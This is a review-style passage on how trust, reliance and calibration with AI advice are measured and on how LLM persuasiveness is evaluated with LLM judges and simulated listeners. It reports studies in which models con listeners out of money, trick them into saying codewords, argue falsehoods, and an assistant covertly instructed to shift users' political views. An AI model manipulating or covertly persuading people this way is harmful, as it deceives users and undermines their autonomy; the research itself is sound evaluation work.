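Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 70 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 88% | 71% |
| Distance from the chatbot's accuracy (80%) | 8 points | 9 points |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 87.5% |
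| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 80% | 5% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 10% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 82% | 99% |

Anna barely tells right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers she accepted, 82 per cent were right, compared with 80 per cent if she had accepted them all. A researcher who compared only overall acceptance with accuracy would still call her slightly better calibrated than Ben.

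If Anna trusted the chatbot less, she would probably reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, so persuading her to do so wouldn't solve her problem. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that more trust in AI makes people less likely to reject good advice, but that to avoid bad advice they need to recognise reasons not to rely on it.

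Anna may also have accepted many answers because she already believed them. To exclude those cases, researchers ask people for their own answer first and then look only at questions on which the AI disagrees. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports the switch rate, the share of these disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It also calculates overreliance and underreliance from only these disagreements, so those figures aren't comparable with Anna's.

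Other researchers ask people how likely each answer is to be right. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

> expected calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy in the group)

Suppose a user is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers, of which 50 are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 30 are right. Her average confidence is 78 per cent, close to the chatbot's accuracy of 80 per cent. But she is overconfident by about 7 points in the first group and underconfident by 15 in the second, so her calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by group size, is 10 points.

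Someone can have a low calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, a user who is 80 per cent confident in every answer has a calibration error of zero but can't tell which answers are wrong. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If accepting an answer counts as higher confidence than rejecting it, and ties count as half, Anna's AUC is .55.

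### What people think a model knows

People who judge a chatbot's answers to hard questions may do little better than Anna. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed Americans a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now outdated. Participants' average AUC was about .59 or .60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, had AUCs between .75 and .78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

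Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the selected questions right, so even someone with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy could have expected a higher score.

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well people told them apart, was .54 for long explanations and .57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People would probably also rate the longer explanations higher on a competence scale.

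Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved. But the answers participants then chose were no more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam questions, they accepted the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent of the same cases. Outside an experiment, people can look up an answer they learn is doubtful, which would make well-calibrated confidence more useful than it was here.

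### Links that lead nowhere

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that adding references and links to AI search answers increased trust by the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid. The 4,927 participants, who were representative of American adults, read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines.

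Li and Aral measured trust by asking whether the response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. By the definitions used here, these items measure message credibility. The five items had an alpha above .87 and all loaded on one factor, so the scale passed the usual checks, but its scores did not distinguish real support from fake.

The experiment varied the links but not the truth of the answers. Someone who ignored a broken link under a correct answer wasn't necessarily wrong about the content. The result shows that credibility ratings don't reveal whether the evidence behind an answer exists, but the experiment didn't test how often people would believe a false answer with links.

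Some answers also came with a statement of what percentage of users had found them helpful. The researchers drew this percentage at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others, so it was unrelated to quality. High percentages still raised trust and low ones reduced it. Colour highlighting that showed how certain the model was of each passage reduced trust on average, even when it marked passages of high certainty. This could help or harm calibration, depending on whether people lost trust mainly in the weaker passages. We can't tell whether they did from an average for the whole answer.

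People who trusted the AI's results more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. Trust ratings are thus related to behaviour, but it is unclear whether more trusting people scrutinised the results less, because they spent less time on them but may have clicked on sources to check the results.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience how far to trust a particular chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for one option. In the first four conversations the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned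 the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser and feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, feedback (experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, no feedback (experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI, feedback (experiment 3) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
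| AI, no feedback (experiment 3) | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| AI, feedback (experiment 4) | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Human, feedback (experiment 4) | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who received feedback relied much less on an AI that had misled them, but for those who received none, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on reliance. The third experiment provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

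Chance could explain much of the 61 per cent in the first experiment. The fifth question was one that the participant had been unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with most confidence. The chance rate was about 3 per cent, and the 21 per cent who followed the discredited AI were not significantly more than that, so feedback protected people fairly well when they knew the answer.

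A good record also made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, the AI's fifth answer was wrong for about half of the participants, regardless of its record. Among those who had seen four correct answers and then received a false one, 96 per cent accepted it. They had sensibly adjusted their trust to the AI's past accuracy, but they couldn't tell that this answer was wrong.

Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell the AI's true answers from its false ones. In the second experiment, the first conversation was about a question that participants felt sure of. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 88 per cent if its answer was true and 54 per cent if it was false. But people who resisted a false answer didn't become warier of the next one, perhaps because nobody confirmed that they had been right to object. Earlier experiments had found that people could judge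 human advisers without feedback, but those advisers gave numerical estimates, which can be obviously wrong, such as a date of 1450 for the US constitution. An AI that picks the wrong one of two options can defend it with a plausible explanation.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Reliance on the AI rose from 55 per cent when its record was mixed to 90 per cent when it was perfect. For human advisers, the increase from 45 to 51 per cent was not significant, and the increase for the AI was significantly larger. The human advisers were other participants who had been told which answer to defend, and many defended it badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 4.8 per cent for the AI. Some errors were obvious, such as the claim that Mount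 Everest is less than a mile tall, so listeners may have concluded that these advisers had been right by luck. Beliefs about machines probably don't fully explain the difference between AI and human advisers, since 53 per cent of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

The AI was more persuasive than a human even before it had a track record. In the first conversation, 83 per cent of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a human. A perfect record added little to this initial trust. The difference between the AI with a perfect record and the one that made mistakes arose mostly because people lost trust in the latter.

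On the fifth question of this experiment, the AI persuaded 78 per cent of people when its answer was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded 65 per cent when right and 33 per cent when wrong. The gap between right and wrong answers was 15 percentage points for the AI and 32 for humans, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant.

Participants also rated their adviser after the conversations. In the second experiment, they said that the AI with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 against 4.0 out of 7), even though they had relied on both equally. Asking about errors can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show in behaviour. Participants were worse at judging motives. In the first experiment, those who had met the always-wrong AI thought it about equally likely that it was making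 mistakes (5.7) and that it had been instructed to mislead them (5.9), which was the real reason for its wrong advice. Even after five conversations and prompt feedback, they had little basis for rating its intentions, as they would have to on a goodwill scale.

Real chatbots scatter their errors among good answers, and feedback in daily life is slower and less clear than in these experiments, if it comes at all. Both differences should make it harder for people to match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy.

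### A warmer assistant and an unchanged decision

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, compares participants' answers to trust questionnaires with a decision they made. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK learned about an invented city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

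All participants heard the same arguments. A warm version of the assistant added praise and emojis, and a personalised version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Participants noticed both changes, but neither had a detectable effect on emotional trust or on trust in the assistant's competence. Warmth and personalisation, when used alone, each reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one.

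None of this detectably changed the decision. Whichever version they talked with, between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it went on to approve it. A yes-or-no decision is a coarse measure, and a few points of confidence may not be enough to change it. Still, the plain assistant was more influential than the warm one when measured by confidence, but not detectably so when measured by decisions.

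Trust in the assistant's competence predicted who changed their decision (standardised coefficient .21), while emotional trust did not. But people filled in the trust questionnaire after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it, so predicting their behaviour from a trust scale would have given the wrong result.

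### How well trust scores predict reliance

Other studies report how closely trust scores are related to reliance on AI. *PaperTrail* (2026) measured reliance by how little people edited text that a model had written about research papers. Srinivasan and Thomason had people solve 30 problems with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. They checked whether the rating predicted what people did next.

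| Study | Reliance measure | Link with trust |
|---|---|---|
| *PaperTrail*, ordinary interface | Leaving the model's text unedited | r = .57 |
| *PaperTrail*, claims linked to evidence | Leaving the model's text unedited | Not significant |
| Yazan and colleagues | Rejecting the experts' budget | Standardised coefficient of .21, competence only |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Switching to the AI's answer | r = .80 to .95, across trust levels |

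The correlations in the last row look far stronger than the others because they are calculated from averages. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level and calculated a switch rate for each level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose there are equal numbers of decisions at trust levels 1 to 5, and people switch in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of them. The correlation is 1.00 across the five levels but .28 across individual decisions. The figures from .80 to .95 therefore show that average reliance rises steadily with trust, but a trust rating may still poorly predict what one person will do.

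The correlation of .57 in *PaperTrail* means that people's rankings on trust and on reliance share about a third of their variance. This correlation is substantial but too weak for a measure of trust to replace a record of behaviour. It was no longer significant when the interface showed the evidence for each claim. People who see the evidence may depend less on their general opinion of the model, though chance could also explain the difference.

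*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. The review adds that a high or low score cannot show whether people have good judgement, because that depends on whether their trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's data, doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms and received diagnoses from an AI. When their trust in the AI was high, they switched to 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Higher trust predicted more acceptance of both correct and wrong advice, so trust could be a good measure of reliance without measuring accuracy.

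The ratings were still useful. When people rated their trust above 8 out of 10, the researchers added reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Giving such reasons every time helped less. The researchers also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour with the AI, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or low. Asking people how much they trust an AI can therefore provide useful information that a log of their decisions doesn't.

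### Two concepts, one measurement

Researchers often fail to distinguish trust from reliance when measuring them. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are separate concepts, but that studies measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. Conversely, De Duro and colleagues call one of the two factors in their trust index "reliance on LLMs", although it consists of questionnaire answers.

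The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking them. A researcher who inferred trust from use would have wrongly concluded that the students trusted AI more than experts. Interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but these are consistent with Lee and See's older argument that circumstances can make reliance differ from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures for decisions made with AI, recommends treating reliance as a behavioural concept separate from trust. It notes that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

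Self-reported trust is hard to compare with accuracy because the two are measured in different units. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 people in the UK judge 15 predictions by an AI that classifies images of skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100, and the researchers scored calibration as the distance between trust and the AI's performance. But a trust rating of 70 doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. A patient might believe it is right 95 per cent of the time and still rate her trust at 40, because a missed melanoma could kill her. How well calibrated trust appears also depends on the measure of performance. Trust in individual predictions came closest to the AI's accuracy on the cases participants had seen, while scores on a general trust questionnaire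 came closest to its recall, the share of melanomas it detected.

Ventura and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also asking people to estimate the AI's accuracy, which can be compared directly with its actual accuracy. But ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at between .87 and .93, so participants hardly distinguished them and may have been giving one overall impression three times. The study also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This fits what Jones and colleagues found for chatbots, since participants never learned which predictions were correct.

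### When there is no agreed right answer

Benk and Sokol object more fundamentally that calibration presupposes somebody who knows the right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. A calibration study would record appropriate reliance on a correct recommendation, without recording that length was the wrong thing to ask about or that he might have done better to turn back.

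They distinguish small-world decisions, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world ones, where people are still working out what they want and what could happen. Advice can also change the standard by which people judge it. Suppose a chatbot convinces a woman that a short commute matters more than salary and then recommends the job nearer home. She may be delighted with the advice, but she is judging it by a standard the chatbot gave her.

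One reply is that researchers need a more precise theory of good decisions that specifies the value and probability of each outcome. Benk and Sokol answer that such a theory works only after someone has defined the problem, which is the hard part of a large-world decision. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so their objection doesn't undermine the results on exam questions and diagnoses, but it limits how far those results apply to advice about careers, families or politics.

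Researchers can still measure influence in such cases. Yazan and colleagues designed their flood-barrier decision so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, and counted how many people switched. The assistant changed some people's decisions, but the experiment can't show overreliance because no decision was wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead studied how people choose among AI advisers for personal and moral questions when an adviser may share their conclusion but not their values, or the reverse. The distinction matters because people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in the paper. Records of real conversations can add evidence of whether users question an answer, although they don't show most of the decisions users make later (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

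Researchers may be able to check facts in an answer even when they can't score its recommendation as right or wrong. For example, a chatbot might advise a man to move his father into a particular care home because a nurse is on duty there every night. A phone call to the home could establish whether there is a night nurse. Researchers could give some people a true version of that claim and others a false one, then count how many in each group accept it, as with Anna and Ben. This would show whether people are more likely to accept the claim when it is true, but not whether the father should move.

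## Language models as raters and simulated audiences

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive. The *Levers* experiments needed almost 77,000 participants to compare 19 language models, and developers release new models every few months. Some tests would harm the participants, for instance by letting a chatbot con them out of their savings. Many researchers therefore use a language model instead of people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 27 papers, describes 30 methods that involve no human participants.

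The simplest substitute for human participants is an LLM judge, a language model that reads a text or conversation and scores how persuasive it is, as readers do when they rate perceived message effectiveness. Another is a simulated listener, a model that plays a person and states an opinion before and after reading the arguments, like a participant in an attitude-change experiment. Researchers can also train a small model to predict how people will compare texts. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent collected the data for one such model in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They paired short texts with versions that a language model had made more or less persuasive, and had several people compare the language of each pair.

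A judge or a trained scorer can at best reproduce human ratings, so it is still open to O'Keefe's objection that the higher-rated of two messages often isn't the more effective one. Judges can, however, substitute for raters fairly well. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and an LLM judge agreed with the majority in 72 per cent of cases. On average, 65 per cent of people sided with the majority. This is a fairer benchmark for the judge than the rate at which any two people agreed with each other (56 per cent), because a majority is easier to match than one person.

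### Nine methods and fifteen models

If these methods all measure how persuasive a model is, they should rank models in much the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested this by running nine published methods on the same fifteen models, from a small one released in 2023 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They adapted the methods so that GPT-4.1 mini was always the simulated listener and GPT-4o always the judge.

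| Method | The model's task | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Scorer trained on human comparisons |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | LLM judge, which compares the result with a justification by GPT-4 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Listener's stated opinion before and after |
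| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Listener's stated intentions |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant person to agree to a harmless request | LLM judge, which rates the attempt |
| False Claim | Write a paragraph in support of a falsehood | Whether the listener then gives the false answer |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Whether the other two debaters adopt it |
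| MakeMePay | Con someone who has $100 | Dollars handed over |
| MakeMeSay | Trick someone into saying a secret codeword | Whether the listener says it without noticing |

False Claim, Mislead Debate, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay require manipulation. A model can do well on the other five by arguing honestly, although Benign Request also offers the model a list of manipulative strategies.

The scores are in different units, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, the formula is:

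> rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose one method ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same models 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84/120, or .30. The model ranked first by the first method drops to third under the second, and the model ranked third drops to last.

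The real methods agreed slightly less than that, with an average rank correlation of .25 across the eight that were reliable enough to analyse. Two methods with that correlation would agree on which of two models is more persuasive roughly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

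Low agreement could simply mean that the methods are noisy. To check, Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split each method's test items into two random halves and compared the models' scores on each half. Reliability was between .82 and .99 for eight methods. It was only .74 for Mislead Debate, apparently because the researchers had capped the length of its messages, so they left it out of most analyses. They then estimated how closely the methods would agree without noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities. This raised the average correlation among the eight methods only to .29.

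Fifteen models is a small sample, and the margin of error for the average runs from 0 to .50. Even .50 would be low for measures of a single concept, where .70 is a common benchmark, so the methods can't all be measuring the same thing. This doesn't show which of them is right, if any. One of the nine might disagree with the others because it predicts human reactions well.

Even close agreement between the methods would not prove that they measure persuasion, because they might all reflect general ability. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to that of two standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following (a rank correlation of .90) than to that of any other persuasion method. When the researchers removed the influence of general ability from all the rankings, the average agreement fell from .25 to .15.

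Agreement was weakest among the models that matter most for safety. It averaged .35 among the ten models that the researchers ran themselves and .00 among the other five, which included the four that scored highest on the two ability tests. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and models of similar ability are harder to rank. Even so, much of the overall agreement seems to come from ranking the weakest models near the bottom.

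### When a low score means refusal

A model that refuses to play a con artist collects no money, so it gets the same MakeMePay score as a model that tries and fails. In their main analysis, Dementaviciute and colleagues counted refusals as zero. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, average agreement rose from .25 to .34. More than half of the increase came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1's attempts at MakeMeSay, since it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused.

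Some refusals are harder to spot because the model still writes a paragraph. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever declined to write one for False Claim, but 64 per cent of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. When it did support the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. The 91 per cent may overstate its persuasiveness, since it may have supported mainly claims that were easy to defend. But the refusals clearly affected the ranking. False Claim's average correlation with the other methods was −.26 when the researchers used all the paragraphs and .38 when they used only those that supported the falsehood.

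A score on such a task therefore combines ability with willingness. Suppose one model attempts 20 per cent of manipulative tasks and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, while another attempts all of them and succeeds in 30 per cent. The second model scores higher, at 30 per cent against 18, even though the first would be much more useful to a fraudster who found a way to stop it refusing.

This could explain why Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five methods that allow honest argument but among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation methods. The honest methods agreed moderately with one another (.56), while the manipulation methods hardly agreed (.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this split as tentative because they tried eighteen ways of grouping only eight methods, and no grouping remained significant after they corrected for the number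 tried.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found something similar when they measured how often six models manipulated others in settings from negotiations to office-style workflows. The models' rankings in different settings had an average correlation of only .055, so a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another.

### Recognising a change of mind and predicting one

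To check an automated score, researchers have to compare it with what people did. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView is useful for this because its users post an opinion, invite replies and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster, read each reply and decided whether it had changed their view.

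The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between .08 and .18. Because half of the replies had succeeded, a kappa of .18 means that the best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59 per cent of the time.

The study didn't ask human readers to make the same predictions, and they might not have done much better, because a post reveals only part of what its author thinks. Some replies without a delta may also have changed the poster's mind a little. But the models' predictions agreed with each other more than with the posters' judgements, which suggests that the models share habits of judgement that people don't.

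Posters were more likely to change their minds after replies whose vocabulary differed from their own post's, while the models favoured replies that overlapped with it. The models also gave more weight than people did to signals of credibility, such as personal experience, professional expertise or an authoritative source, and less to emotion. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42 per cent of the time but models only 24 per cent of the time on average, though these figures are imprecise because such replies were rare.

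The models' answers also depended heavily on the role they were given. Judging from the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20 per cent of the same replies when it played an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

A validation test for a persuasion benchmark seems to contradict these results. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) also used recorded ChangeMyView discussions, and had an LLM judge score how far each challenger had persuaded the poster. The judge gave a higher score to a discussion that had earned a delta than to one that had not 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

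The two tasks are very different. The *Ψ-Bench* judge read the whole discussion and was instructed to base its score on the poster's replies. If a poster writes "I hadn't thought of that, you've convinced me", the judge only has to recognise that the challenger succeeded. The models in the study by Chen, Chen and Li saw the argument but not the reaction, so they had to predict it.

Han and colleagues also tested prediction by deleting the poster's last reply, having a simulated poster write a new one and giving the result to the same judge. The 96 per cent figure fell to 67 per cent, or 60.5 per cent when the simulated poster had no description of the real poster's personality and background. GPT-5.5's yes-or-no answers work out at about 59 per cent on the same measure, so the two studies largely agree when the models have to predict the reaction. An LLM judge can be good at processing transcripts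 of real people talking to a chatbot without being a good substitute for those people.

### How simulated listeners differ from people

A language model simulating a listener has to predict how that person would react. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) checked such predictions for individual people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using a description of that person's background and personality.

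When the models also received the participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias towards either side. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. When the models also had to estimate the starting opinion, all six produced final opinions that differed systematically from people's. Automated persuasion tests usually have no real person's starting opinion to use.

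The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were practically unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. Participants disagreed so much that there was little consensus to match, which makes this result less damning. However, the models kept favouring the same comments whichever person they were simulating, so a simulated audience of 391 may react more like a single reader than like a real crowd.

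Some simulated listeners are also persuaded by repeated assertion without any argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. On average, this moved ordinary simulated listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one dialogue about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the listener from 2.7 to 3.0 on a 100-point scale, while repetition moved it to 92.

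Moore and colleagues also built a listener whose beliefs form a network, so that a change in one belief alters related beliefs by a fixed rule. They compared repetition with five advanced language models as persuaders. Repetition ranked last with this listener, second with an ordinary listener, and first with an ordinary listener whose instructions described the network. A developer using an ordinary listener could therefore conclude that repetition is more persuasive than most of these models.

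The evidence that the network-based listener resembles people is weaker. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary listener, but an LLM judge gave those scores. All three listeners' final beliefs differed by almost the same amount from those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. The researchers tested the repeating persuader only on simulated listeners, so the study doesn't show how people would react to it.

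Researchers often have to instruct simulated listeners to resist persuasion. Han and colleagues added a line saying that the person doesn't easily accept other viewpoints, because language models are too easy to influence. In Benign Request, the listener agreed to almost everything until it was instructed not to. A success rate of 60 per cent therefore depends partly on how stubborn the researchers made the listener, and doesn't show that the model would persuade 60 per cent of people.

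Training a model to do well with such listeners could also teach it a style that is less persuasive to people. If simulated listeners overvalue credibility signals, as the ChangeMyView results suggest, the model would learn to cite experts and credentials. In the human conversations Moore and colleagues analysed, more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. This is only a correlation, and their own sample had 32 conversations, but they found the same pattern in an older set of 750.

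### Using the scores to decide on a release

Persuasion scores can influence whether a company releases a model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. In the nine-method comparison, seven of the fifteen models ranked as the most persuasive under at least one method. A rule that held back the most persuasive model could therefore hold back any of those seven, depending on which method the regulator chose.

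A regulator who receives a low score needs to know what the model had to do and how often it refused, including cases where it accepted the task but then did something else. Developers can separate ability from willingness by testing both the version they plan to release and one from before the final safety training. OpenAI has done this with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Outside researchers usually have access only to the released version, so their scores combine ability and willingness.

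The task should also match the risk being evaluated. MakeMePay is more relevant to fraud than Rewrite Text is, however reliable Rewrite Text may be. Repeating a test with another listener is also worthwhile, but adding another task may matter more. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model in two of the methods, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at .77 and .83, far above the average agreement between methods.

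None of this shows whether a model's score predicts its effect on people. For honest persuasion, researchers could test this by running the automated methods on the 19 models that *Levers* tested on human participants and checking which method ranks the models in the same order. A method that reproduced that order might still fail for fraud or deception, since the rankings for honest and manipulative tasks have so little in common. Researchers can't ethically run the equivalent human experiment for those tasks. A high score on a manipulative task is still a good reason to investigate a model before releasing it, because it shows that the model will at least try to manipulate, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model would fail to manipulate a person.

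## Evidence from AI systems in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to read a particular message or discuss a particular topic. Outside a study, people choose what to read, whom to ask and when to stop. A chatbot that can change people's minds about tax policy won't do so if they only ask it for recipes. Evidence from everyday use shows how often people use AI in ways that could persuade them, but it usually includes little about what they thought, and it can seldom establish cause.

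### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* can establish causation because the researchers randomly chose which participants' assistants had a hidden purpose. They built an assistant with the usual features of a commercial chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone spent four weeks getting familiar with the assistant before the main experiment.

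For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants had a version of the assistant that was privately instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. The other participants had the same assistant without these instructions, and in the final survey the researchers assigned 632 of them to one open conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view, as in a standard persuasion experiment.

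| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers planned in advance. For the last row, they counted support for the payment as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. The interval excludes an effect near 21 points but not a gain of 3, which could decide a close election if millions of people used the assistant. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

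### Why the covert persuasion did so little

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and a list of suggested topics to create more openings. By the end, 60 per cent had seen at least one mention, but the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

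Lack of exposure can't fully explain the covert assistant's smaller effect. Being assigned the covert assistant raised the share of people who encountered its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected attitudes only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

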